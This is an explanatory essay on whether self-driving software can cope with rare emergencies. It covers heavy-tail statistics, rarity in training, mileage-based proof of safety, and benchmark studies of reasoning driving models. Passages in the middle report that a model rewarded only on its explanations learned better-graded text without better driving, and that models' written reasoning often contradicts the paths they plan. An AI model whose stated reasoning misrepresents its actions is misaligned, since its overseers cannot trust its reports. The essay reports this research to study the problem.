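Safety researcher Philip Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. His summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. He concludes that cars also need to detect surprises so that they can stay safe while uncertain. He was tentative about the premise at the time, and a slide in his *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

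By 2026 Koopman was more confident. He compares training data to a million Powerball lottery tickets, which would probably include a $50,000 prize but not the jackpot. Someone who knew the lottery only from those tickets would miss its most important outcome. Training data can likewise miss severe crashes, which are rare but do great harm. He also doubts that every fix works, and suspects, though he admits this is speculation, that bad behaviour is harder to remove from a network trained end to end. The calculations above are therefore optimistic, because they assume that each fix succeeds and that no new kinds of surprise appear.

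A heavy tail would support the second premise most strongly, because the training would always miss some crises, however large the fleet. It would not support the third premise, that a good outcome needs a new solution. If slowing down dealt with 95 per cent of the surprises in the three-group example, the fleet after a billion miles would meet a surprise that needed more than slowing down about once every 220,000 miles.

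### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can partly check how heavy the tail is. During the Second World War, the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing needed to estimate the probability of things that had not yet appeared in their data, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. Their estimate needs only two counts:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

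*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain the problem. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. Simple counting gives every colour not yet drawn a probability of zero, which is usually wrong. If we remove one draw at random from the list, its colour will be missing from the remaining draws only if it appeared exactly once. The share of draws whose colour appeared only once therefore estimates, from data already collected, how often a draw shows a new colour.

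In Koopman's example, a billion miles of testing brings 1,000 surprises whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. With 100 kinds, hardly any kind appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is about 99 per cent. Sorting the log by kind therefore makes it possible to distinguish the two cases.

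*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case error for the method that works out to about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 events. That accuracy holds only if the events are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, and driving often breaks both conditions. If one storm causes events in fifty cars, those events aren't independent, and moving to another city changes the distribution. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) similarly object to testing by mileage because some failures are neither random nor independent.

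Somebody also has to decide what counts as one kind of situation. Logging every double-parked van as unique makes nearly everything in the log appear once, so the tail of rare events looks endless, while using a single entry for "obstacle" makes the tail disappear. One example may also be too few for reliable behaviour, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This could help engineers decide when a system should decline to act on its own judgement.

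### The curse of rarity

Self-driving software can learn very little from an emergency even when the training data includes it. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's weights, and applies the average change. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation, about 99 out of 100 batches of 10,000 examples will contain none. The ordinary examples still change the weights. Those changes cancel out in the long run, but in any single batch they leave random noise that can drown out the useful signal from a rare dangerous example.

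Liu and Feng's theorem compares two ways of estimating the right change, one using all the data and the other counting only the dangerous examples. If a fraction p of the data is dangerous, then:

variance using all the data ≥ (1 ÷ p) × variance using only the dangerous examples

For an event that appears in one example in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger, so the typical error is about 1,000 times larger. The paper calls this growth exponential because it measures rarity on a logarithmic scale. In terms of probability, an event ten times as rare gives ten times the variance.

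The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing useful on average, and that they change the weights as much as dangerous ones do. Liu and Feng argue that the second assumption is roughly true at the start of training, when the weights are random. Later, the network handles ordinary scenes well, so these scenes should change the weights only slightly, and the noise is probably less severe than the theorem implies.

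Liu and Feng report that existing methods for unbalanced data can handle up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they have fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

Unlike Koopman, Liu and Feng consider the shape of the tail inessential, since even a single kind of emergency would be hard to learn if it were rare enough. The two arguments are compatible, though, because Koopman is mainly concerned with surprises that the fleet has never recorded, and Liu and Feng with ones that it has. Their result therefore broadens the second premise to include crises that are in the training data but that the software has, for practical purposes, not learned to handle.

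One remedy the theorem also suggests is to train mainly on dangerous examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier and longer version, add that the software needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it learns both what worked and what failed. Another remedy is to drive so defensively that fewer dangerous situations arise. For example, a car that keeps well back from a van on a slope may never have to escape from it.

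### How many miles would prove a car safe

Even if a car had learned to handle every emergency, its makers would find it hard to prove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To be confident to a level C that the fleet is at least that safe, it needs this many miles without a death:

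n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

That is the easiest of the three tests in the report. The others ask for the fleet's rate to within 20 per cent, or for good evidence that it is 20 per cent lower than the human rate:

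| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A larger safety advantage takes fewer miles to demonstrate. By the same method, a fleet with half the human death rate would need to drive roughly 1.1 billion miles to show it. By 2015 Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, which was close to the smallest figure for crashes but less than 1 per cent of any figure for deaths. Today's larger fleets can feasibly drive the miles required for every figure in the injury and crash columns, but the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which any software update could change.

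These numbers don't support any of the critics' three premises, though people sometimes treat them as a reason to doubt the cars. A perfect driver would need just as many miles to pass the first test. The calculation also counts every death the same way, so a fleet could pass by avoiding ordinary crashes even if it failed in every strange one.

Simulation is one way to reduce the mileage. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts by noting that correct driving is hard to define. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, whether it drove correctly depends on whether it endangered anyone else and on what the specification forbids. The paper therefore measures something simpler, such as the shortest time to a collision in each simulated drive, and estimates how often that falls below a safe threshold. A car that ran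 the light safely would do well on this measure despite breaking a rule. But the estimate applies only to the traffic in the simulator, so a simulator without runaway trucks will not show how the car handles one. Liu and Feng add that many such methods can handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

### Good responses without a matching example

None of these results shows that a good response requires a matching example, and human drivers are evidence that it doesn't. In the world of 10,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years will meet about 500 surprises. Nearly all of them will be new to that driver, who will see fewer than 5 per cent of the kinds that exist. If a good response required a matching example, people would fail almost every time they were surprised.

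Koopman thinks people succeed partly because they have "robust world models", which let them extrapolate beyond their experience. He thinks machine learning has no common sense and at best fakes it unevenly. That may be a fair judgement of present systems, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic of the long tail.

The limits on copying don't apply directly to a planner that searches among possible paths, because it needs a good forecast of what each path will lead to, not a recording of someone taking it. Search can also reduce the number of different rare events the software has to handle. Software that identifies objects treats a loose horse, a sliding sofa and a runaway skip as three different events, but a planner with laser ranging may be able to treat each as a solid object that will occupy a certain space in two seconds. This doesn't help with Koopman's stop sign on a loose pole,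 where the right action depends on what the person holding it intends. Search is therefore more likely to help find new paths than to help identify justified exceptions to a rule.

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own trials, has already produced good decisions in unprecedented situations. In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and Feng put the number of possible states in the board game Go at about 10³⁶⁰, so a program keeps meeting positions that nobody has ever played. Systems that combine reinforcement learning with search still play better than any human. Go is easier than driving, partly because its rules fix the result of every move. Every practice game also ends in a win or a loss that the program can learn from, whereas most simulated drives end without any danger, so the curse of rarity returns unless engineers add more dangerous scenes.

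General knowledge may fill some of the remaining gap. Liu and Feng note that people usually learn to drive in under a hundred hours, presumably because they already know much about objects and other people. Models trained on large amounts of text and images might give a car some of that background, although Liu and Feng warn that such models also produce false information. Koopman adds that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, where an error would do the most harm. Experiments are needed to show how well self-play and reasoning models work in practice.

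In the case of the runaway van, the software is missing only a small piece of knowledge, which is that a van with nobody at the wheel will not brake. If the software can predict that, an ordinary search could find the driveway entrance, even if no car in the training data had ever escaped into one.

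## Experiments on rare and unfamiliar road scenes

Software that predicts that an empty van won't brake must still use that prediction to plan a good path. Researchers test this in closed-loop simulations and open-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the software plans the next few seconds of a recorded scene, and testers score how closely its plan matches a path they consider good. Open-loop tests need fewer resources and can easily use real camera images, but the software never has to recover from its own errors.

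### Planning by disagreement

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARNOVEL, a benchmark that tests driving software on types of scene absent from its training, such as roundabouts and hills. The researchers knew of no existing benchmark for this. CARNOVEL runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and measures whether the software's uncertainty rises when it makes mistakes, how many manoeuvres it completes, and how efficiently it learns when an expert supervises it.

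One method uses several networks trained on the same recordings of expert driving. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a possible path through a given scene. The networks mostly agree in familiar scenes because they were all trained to fit the same recordings. Nothing in the recordings forces them to agree about an unfamiliar scene, so a wide spread of estimates is a warning sign.

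The estimates also guide the choice of path. If qₖ(y) is network k's estimate for path y, the most cautious version of the method computes:

value of path y = the lowest log qₖ(y) from any network k

It then picks the path with the highest value. Suppose three networks rate two paths at a roundabout on a simplified scale from 0 to 10. Driving straight across the middle gets 9, 9 and 1, while going round gets 6, 6 and 5. Cutting across has the higher average, but the cautious planner goes round because that path's lowest rating is 5 rather than 1.

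On real recordings from Boston, the planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 3.29 metres with this rule and 3.64 metres with an earlier single-network method. The paper also reports that its methods outperformed all the others tested on CARNOVEL. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) used the benchmark again, but notes that a CARLA update had changed the graphics and pedestrian behaviour, so its scores are not comparable with those from older versions.

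Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal a mistake they all share, such as a confident prediction that the runaway van will brake. Getting through an unfamiliar roundabout shows at most that the software can find a new path. For scenes in which no path looks safe, Filos and colleagues let the software ask an expert driver, much as robotaxis now ask remote assistants.

### Practice without human examples

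Driving software can also learn through self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself, as Go programs do, instead of imitating people. Apple researchers applied this to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using a fast simulator called Gigaflow. Copies of one network controlled the simulated road users. They learned by reinforcement over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without human examples, and received rewards for reaching their destinations and penalties for crashes and other bad driving.

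The finished network beat earlier software on three independent benchmarks, including tests in recorded human traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. This is strong evidence that driving software can do more than memorise human driving, because this network was trained without any examples of it.

The simulation is weaker evidence about strange emergencies. The simulator gave the network the location of everything, so the network didn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. The traffic consisted largely of vehicles controlled to avoid crashing. A van with nobody at the wheel would not appear unless an engineer added one.

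### From scene to sentence to path

Reasoning driving models get their extra knowledge from models trained on large amounts of text and images. They write a short explanation of what the car should do, then output a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes this process in enough detail to trace one scene from start to finish.

Suppose construction barriers stick out into the left side of the car's lane. Two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, record the scene. An encoder divides each image into small patches and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. A 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens. The model also receives the car's recent motion and, in some versions, a route instruction.

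The language model then writes its explanation one token at a time, using about 40 tokens in NVIDIA's speed test. The explanation includes a decision and its cause, such as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers" in a similar scene in the paper.

A second network, the trajectory decoder, produces the movement. It starts with 64 pairs of random numbers, one pair for each successive tenth of a second. Each pair stands for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path. Over several steps (five in the speed test), the decoder turns these numbers into a plausible plan. At each step it uses the language model's stored results for the images and the explanation.

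Simple equations of motion turn the 64 pairs into positions on the road. For acceleration a, curvature κ, speed v and a time step Δt of 0.1 seconds, the main ones are approximately:

new speed = v + a × Δt

new heading = old heading + κ × v × Δt

A car travelling at 10 metres a second with a path curvature of 0.01 per metre turns by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, in each tenth of a second. Using acceleration and curvature keeps the path smooth and physically possible, which is harder when a model outputs coordinates directly.

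The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation chip, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres. Writing the explanation takes 70 of those milliseconds, so the speed depends on keeping the explanation short. The result is still notable because Waymo considers its own vision-language model too slow for real-time control.

### What NVIDIA's model learns to do

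NVIDIA has 80,000 hours of driving data from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. It added explanations, most of them written by other AI models, to 700,000 video segments. Each explanation has to use decisions from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding, changing lane or pulling over, but the causes it gives aren't limited to a list. A model trained on these explanations may find a new reason for a familiar decision, but it gets no labelled examples of decisions outside the 15.

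The list includes briefly crossing a lane line to get round a blockage, so the model can learn that exception to the rules as a trained response. Other exceptions are less likely to stay in the data. Before people label their share of the clips, they remove any that show illegal or unsafe driving, so they would probably remove a clip of a driver mounting the pavement for an ambulance. The clips also include cars that slow down, move aside or back up for hazards such as a parked vehicle reversing out, which is fairly close to the runaway van example.

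After this training, NVIDIA improves the model with reinforcement learning. A larger AI model grades the explanation, a rule-based program checks whether the path agrees with it, and a third reward favours safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's. The agreement check gives no credit if the program cannot recognise a listed decision in the explanation. The agreement check and the third reward both discourage a solution that nobody foresaw, even though reinforcement learning could in principle discover one.

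NVIDIA also tried rewarding only the explanation. The explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the driving got slightly worse, with the average path error increasing from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. The share of cases in which the path agreed with the explanation fell from 62 to 53 per cent. A model can therefore learn to write better explanations without driving better. Adding the agreement reward raised the share of cases in agreement to 85 per cent and cut the error to 1.92 metres.

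### How well it drives in new places

NVIDIA tested the model in regions excluded from its training. On a set of difficult recordings, a version that wrote explanations had an average error of 0.868 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.994 metres for a version that output only paths. On a less selective set, the error fell by less, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. These figures make both versions look more accurate than they would be in a car, because the test counts only the closest of the six paths the model proposes, and a car can drive only one.

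The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The version with explanations left the road in 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for the version without, a difference of about four or five scenes. It came dangerously close to another road user in 3 per cent of scenes, compared with 4 per cent for the version without. *Alpamayo-R1* reports this as a 25 per cent reduction, but it amounts to about one scene, and the margins of error are 2 and 3 percentage points.

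This simulator rebuilds scenes from real recordings, and the other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. It can generate the view from a slightly different position, but the images become unreliable far from the original route, so NVIDIA excludes any event that happens when the car is more than 4 metres from the recorded path. This is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it leaves untested any escape that takes the car well away from that path.

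Driving in a region the model has never seen may not involve a new kind of emergency. The held-out clips with explanations come from the same list of situations as the training clips, such as stopping for a light or making way for a cyclist. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city traffic without anyone having to intervene, but the example it shows is a stop at a red light.

### A score for rare scenes

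Distance from one recorded path is a crude measure of driving. If the human driver passed a fallen branch on the left, a plan to pass it on the right counts as a large error even if both ways are safe. Waymo tried to correct this in its 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving, which has 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as roadworks, debris on the road and unusual vehicles. Human raters score several possible paths for each test scene, and the software's score depends on how closely its plan matches the paths they preferred. A reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 challenge, according to *Alpamayo-R1*.

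Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second recordings from south-western Germany, and they kept 400 of these for testing. The software receives camera images, the car's motion over the first four seconds and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", then plans the next five seconds.

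The recordings include accidents, road closures, roadworks, snow and a climate protest. They also include night driving and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres an hour, which the researchers count as long-tail because nuScenes, a widely used older dataset, has little of either. Most motorists, however, would find a motorway at night familiar. Scenes with deliberately impossible instructions test flexibility better, because the software has to give up the manoeuvre it was told to make, for example when oncoming traffic blocks the way.

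Each scene has three reference paths, and the score depends on which one the plan most resembles:

| What the plan most resembles | Maximum score |
|---|---|
| The expert driver's path | 10 |
| The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None of the reference paths | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

A partial match earns a proportional share of the score. For instance, a plan that is 75 per cent similar to the wrong-speed path gets 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. Plans in the top four rows can lose up to 2 points for being much jerkier or more winding than the reference.

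The researchers ran 13 models without any extra training on this dataset. The last column below comes from a further experiment, in which a simple controller drove according to the model's words and ignored the path it had planned:

| Model | Average score | Words and path fully agree | Score when a controller follows the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Driving models without reasoning* | | | |
| UniAD | 3.29 | – | – |
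| DMAD | 3.52 | – | – |
| Epona | 2.74 | – | – |
| *Driving models with reasoning* | | | |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 |
| *Robotics and general models with reasoning* | | | |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 |
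| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 3.89 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Three of the four reasoning models built for driving beat all three models without reasoning. The fourth, AutoVLA, scores below UniAD and DMAD, and its plans were on average 22 metres from the expert's path, the largest error of the seven models. The models differ in their training data and design, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the improvement.

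The best average score, 5.06, is only about half of the maximum. The researchers interpret typical scores of about 4 as safe plans that ignore the instruction. But the median for Alpamayo 2 and most of the other driving models is exactly 3.5, the score for a plan that matches no reference path. This suggests that the testers had not anticipated many of the plans, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether those plans were good or bad.

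### When the words and the path disagree

In one example from the paper, the model's text correctly describes the right side of the lane as closed ahead and recommends slowing down and steering slightly left. But the model then produces a path that continues straight at the same speed.

To find out how common this is, Wagner and colleagues compared the steering and the change of speed in each scene, over the first three seconds and again over the last two. A small language model sorted the wording into standard actions, such as "decelerate slightly", and a set of rules did the same for the planned path. The sorting method scored 0.95 out of 1 in a test with paraphrases in three languages, so misreading probably explains little of the disagreement.

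The models' words and planned paths agreed on all four actions in only 3 to 50 per cent of scenes, depending on the model. This is a strict standard, since a single mismatch counts as a failure. Agreement on individual actions ranged from 50 to 77 per cent. Full agreement was still only 21 to 42 per cent when the three general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths, but its words and path fully agreed in only 14 per cent of scenes. With NVIDIA's agreement reward, an earlier model had reached 85 per cent, but on a looser check using NVIDIA's own data.

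For eight of the ten reasoning models, the average score rose when a controller followed the model's words instead of its path. In scenes where the two differed and one scored higher, the words scored higher 86 per cent of the time for AutoVLA and 61 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions. For Alpamayo 2, the words scored higher in only 38 per cent of such scenes, so the path was usually better.

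Wagner and colleagues describe the common problem as a good planner behind a bad decoder, but this may overstate how well the models reason. The researchers had tuned their controller on 500 other recordings from the same dataset, while the models had no such tuning. Some of the gain could therefore come from a controller that already fitted these roads. The general-purpose models also had the difficult task of writing their paths as 25 pairs of coordinates.

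The controller's vocabulary limits what it can be told to do, since it accepts only five kinds of speed change and five kinds of steering. When the researchers translated the expert driver's path into these actions and back, the result scored 5.93 rather than 10. A person could use this vocabulary to describe a swerve, but not to explain that the car should stay in front of another vehicle to protect someone.

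### Removing and scrambling the reasoning

If the written reasoning guides the path, removing it should make the path worse. Wagner and colleagues tested this on the four driving models, either by hiding the text from the part that produces the path or by stopping the model from writing it.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
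| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Three of the models did slightly better without it, though most of the differences are close to the normal variation between runs.

The researchers also scrambled the reasoning of the two Alpamayo models by raising a setting called temperature. A language model picks each token at random from a weighted list, and a higher temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. The explanations turned into strings of unrelated words, numbers and symbols. The path scores fell only moderately, far less than the agreement between the explanations and the paths.

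The text probably has little influence because the trajectory decoder can use the camera images directly. It has even less influence in OneVL, where a separate component writes it and the path doesn't depend on it. The models may still reason usefully inside the network without writing the reasoning down. Training on explanations may also have improved the models, as NVIDIA's comparison suggests, even if the text adds little once the car is driving.

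A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a car could improvise. In the runaway van example, a model might generate text stating that the van has no driver and that the car should pull into the driveway, but then generate a path that keeps the car where it is. The car might also escape while the text describes an ordinary wait behind a parked van.

### Making the car follow the words

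One remedy is to make the car's path depend on written commands. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two networks. The upper network receives the front camera image, the route instruction and the car's recent motion. It reasons about other road users and writes a detailed command, such as to accelerate cautiously while moving slightly left to avoid a construction site. The lower network receives the image and this command, but not the reasoning behind it, and outputs the path.

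The researchers wanted the upper network to draw conclusions from what other drivers do. For example, if an accident blocks the road and the car ahead moves into the opposite lane, the network should infer that traffic in both directions is now sharing that lane. This is close to a justified exception, because the car has to recognise that the usual lane rule no longer fits.

Researchers tested SteerVLA on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. The tests were closed loop, meaning the system's actions affected what happened next. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. SteerVLA scored 90.71, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo, the best earlier system they tested. Its lead was 4.77 points on the full set and 8.04 on 11 rare scenarios they selected, including accidents and blocked junctions. It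 did worse than SimLingo at merging.

SteerVLA's two-network design scored 88.81 when trained on the same simple commands as SimLingo. More detailed commands and written reasoning in the training data added the other 1.9 points of the gain. In one scene, both systems produced the command to slow down behind a blocking vehicle, but SteerVLA braked immediately while SimLingo braked too late and hit the vehicle.

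These results suggest that language can improve driving in unusual scenes when the path actually depends on the language. But SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds to produce each plan, and the simulator was paused during that time. A real car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 35 metres in 2.51 seconds. Gao and colleagues did not try to make the system faster and list this as future work. On real recordings from nuScenes, a version with larger networks performed about as well as existing methods.

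### Scoring a solution nobody foresaw

Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry, and the recorded driver brakes hard and stops in time. KITScenes LongTail uses that as the expert path. If another car crosses an empty bus lane and passes the ladder safely, its plan gets at most 3.5 because it matches none of the reference paths. A sudden swerve is also likely to be jerkier and more winding than the reference, which could reduce the score to 1.5.

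A justified exception can score lower than safe driving that ignores both the instruction and the emergency. If a car mounts an empty pavement to let an ambulance through, and the testers have drawn a path that leaves the road, the plan gets 1. Manfred Kick rescued an unconscious driver on a German motorway by letting the driver's car run into his own. His manoeuvre could match a path for a rear-end collision and get 0.

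Wagner and colleagues have a good reason to give a low score of 3.5 to a plan that resembles nothing the testers expected. Such a plan may break traffic rules, and most such plans are probably worse than the expert's. The researchers' score also correlates better with closed-loop results than plain distance does (0.59 compared with 0.45). But it cannot distinguish the rare brilliant plan from the many poor ones.

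Scoring by outcome solves part of this problem. In Bench2Drive, a path that nobody foresaw can earn full marks if the car completes its route without a violation. But a car could still lose points for mounting the pavement to help an ambulance, and it would lose them for abandoning its trip to protect a stranger. None of these experiments gives credit for breaking a rule to help someone else or for using the car as anything other than transport, so their results are mainly evidence about new paths.

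A fairer test would count harm to everybody in the scene. It would also compare small variations, such as the runaway van with and without a cyclist behind the robotaxi, or with and without a driver at the wheel. None of these variations would appear in the training data.

Nobody can safely film many such scenes, so researchers would have to create them. CARLA can simulate almost any event, but its graphics differ noticeably from real camera images. Reconstructions of real recordings look better but only work near the original route. World models, which are networks trained to predict how a scene will develop, can generate events that no camera recorded, such as Waymo's wrong-way vehicle. They take a lot of computing power to run and sometimes produce visual errors. A world model trained on ordinary traffic may also make the same mistake as the driving software and show the empty van braking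 by itself.

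## How automated and human drivers compare in emergencies

Human drivers have little time to devise a new solution in a road emergency, which usually lasts a few seconds, and they need part of that time just to notice it. Critics who say software fails in a crisis because it cannot devise a new solution imply that a person should do better, though they seldom say so. The crew of flight 232 did devise one, but they had three-quarters of an hour in the air.

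### What a driver can do in two seconds

*How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Green, 2000) reviewed studies of how quickly drivers start to brake. Drivers who know a signal is coming take about 0.7 seconds. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to an unexpected but ordinary signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise, such as an object suddenly moving into the car's path.

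Suppose a crate falls off a lorry and lands 28 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, two seconds away. If a human driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake, the car covers 21 metres in that time. It needs another 12 metres to stop, even braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, so it hits the crate at about 33 kilometres an hour. If software starts braking after half a second (an assumed figure), the car stops almost 9 metres short. Neither the human nor the software improvises here, and the software does better only because it reacts sooner.

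The driver might also have steered round the crate. Adams (1994), in *Review of the Literature on Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers*, found that drivers in an emergency tend to brake even when steering would have had a better chance. How much this habit costs them depends on their speed. Once the driver has reacted, the distances are roughly:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

steering distance = speed × √(2 × sideways distance ÷ sideways acceleration)

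With the same hard braking, and a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared to move the car 2 metres across, they work out as follows:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer round |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 25 m |

The formula for steering ignores the time the car takes to start turning, so it slightly overstates how well steering works. Even so, steering may be the only way to avoid a crash on a fast road, while a driver in a city loses little by always braking. Braking is also the safer choice for someone who hasn't had time to check whether the next lane is free. Software that tracks objects on every side of the car already has that information.

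Many drivers never choose how to respond to an emergency because they don't recognise the danger in time. *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2015) summarises what investigators for the US road safety regulator found at several thousand crash scenes. Where they traced the critical reason to a driver, about 41 per cent of cases involved a failure to recognise the danger, usually through inattention or distraction. Bad decisions, such as driving too fast, accounted for 33 per cent, and poor execution, such as overcorrecting, for 11 per cent. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses findings of this kind to create dangerous situations in a simulator by making the simulated human drivers fail to notice things.

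Some drivers notice the danger and then freeze. It is hard to say how many, because a car that hits an obstacle without braking leaves the same traces whether its driver froze or was looking at a phone.

A driver who has half a second left after noticing the danger can brake, accelerate or steer, but has little time to consider unusual options. Manfred Kick, who stopped an unconscious driver's car with his own, first had time to draw level and look inside. Philip Koopman, who slowed down for a dog on a leash he could not see, acted before there was an emergency. Both cases suggest that people's main advantage is understanding a scene early. In the last two seconds people mostly brake, if they do anything, and the software also brakes.

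### An attentive reference driver

Beating a distracted driver is a low standard, so Waymo also compares its software with a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road, which no real person manages all the time. The company calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo sets the model's reactions. The researchers started from the response times of real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. These times depend on how fast the danger develops. A car that shoots out of a side street is an obvious threat almost at once, whereas one that drifts slowly across the centre line is ambiguous for a while. The ramp-up time measures how long that change takes, and the model fits a straight line:

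response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

If the intercept were 0.5 seconds and the slope 0.5, both made-up values, the reference driver would respond after 1 second to a danger that took 1 second to develop, and after 2 seconds to one that took 3. Lowering the intercept makes the reference driver quicker in every situation, much like choosing a driver from a faster part of the population. Waymo then runs its software and the reference driver through the same scenarios, in which somebody else creates the danger, and compares their collisions, including those likely to injure someone.

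NIEON is a much fairer comparison than the average motorist, but Waymo sets its response time. The model also represents only how soon an attentive person responds and how well that person carries out an ordinary evasive manoeuvre. It could not produce Kick's solution. Software that outperforms NIEON has therefore reacted better than a good driver, but it has not been compared with a good driver's ability to improvise.

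### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They worked out how each vehicle had moved, then replaced one vehicle with a simulated Waymo car.

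In 52 of the 91 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the initiator, the vehicle whose behaviour started the crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, the vehicle that had to deal with somebody else's mistake. The car avoided every crash as the initiator and 82 per cent as the responder. As the responder, it also made the impact less severe in four more cases. The remaining three crashes were unchanged because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

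The software's perfect score as the initiator has little to do with how it handles emergencies. If it stops at a red light that the original driver ran, for example, no emergency arises. That saves lives, but only the responder cases test what the car would do in a crisis, and the software failed to avoid about one in five of those crashes.

Scanlon and colleagues returned to a smaller set of these responder cases in 2022 and ran the attentive reference driver through them too:

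| | Attentive reference driver | Waymo's software |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 62.5% | 75% |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 84% | 93% |

The software avoided one more crash in every eight than the reference driver, a small difference in a small sample. The software left 7 per cent of the original injury risk and the reference driver left 16 per cent, which is a larger difference in proportion. An attentive human would also have prevented most of these deaths, so much of the software's advantage over the people who actually crashed comes from paying attention.

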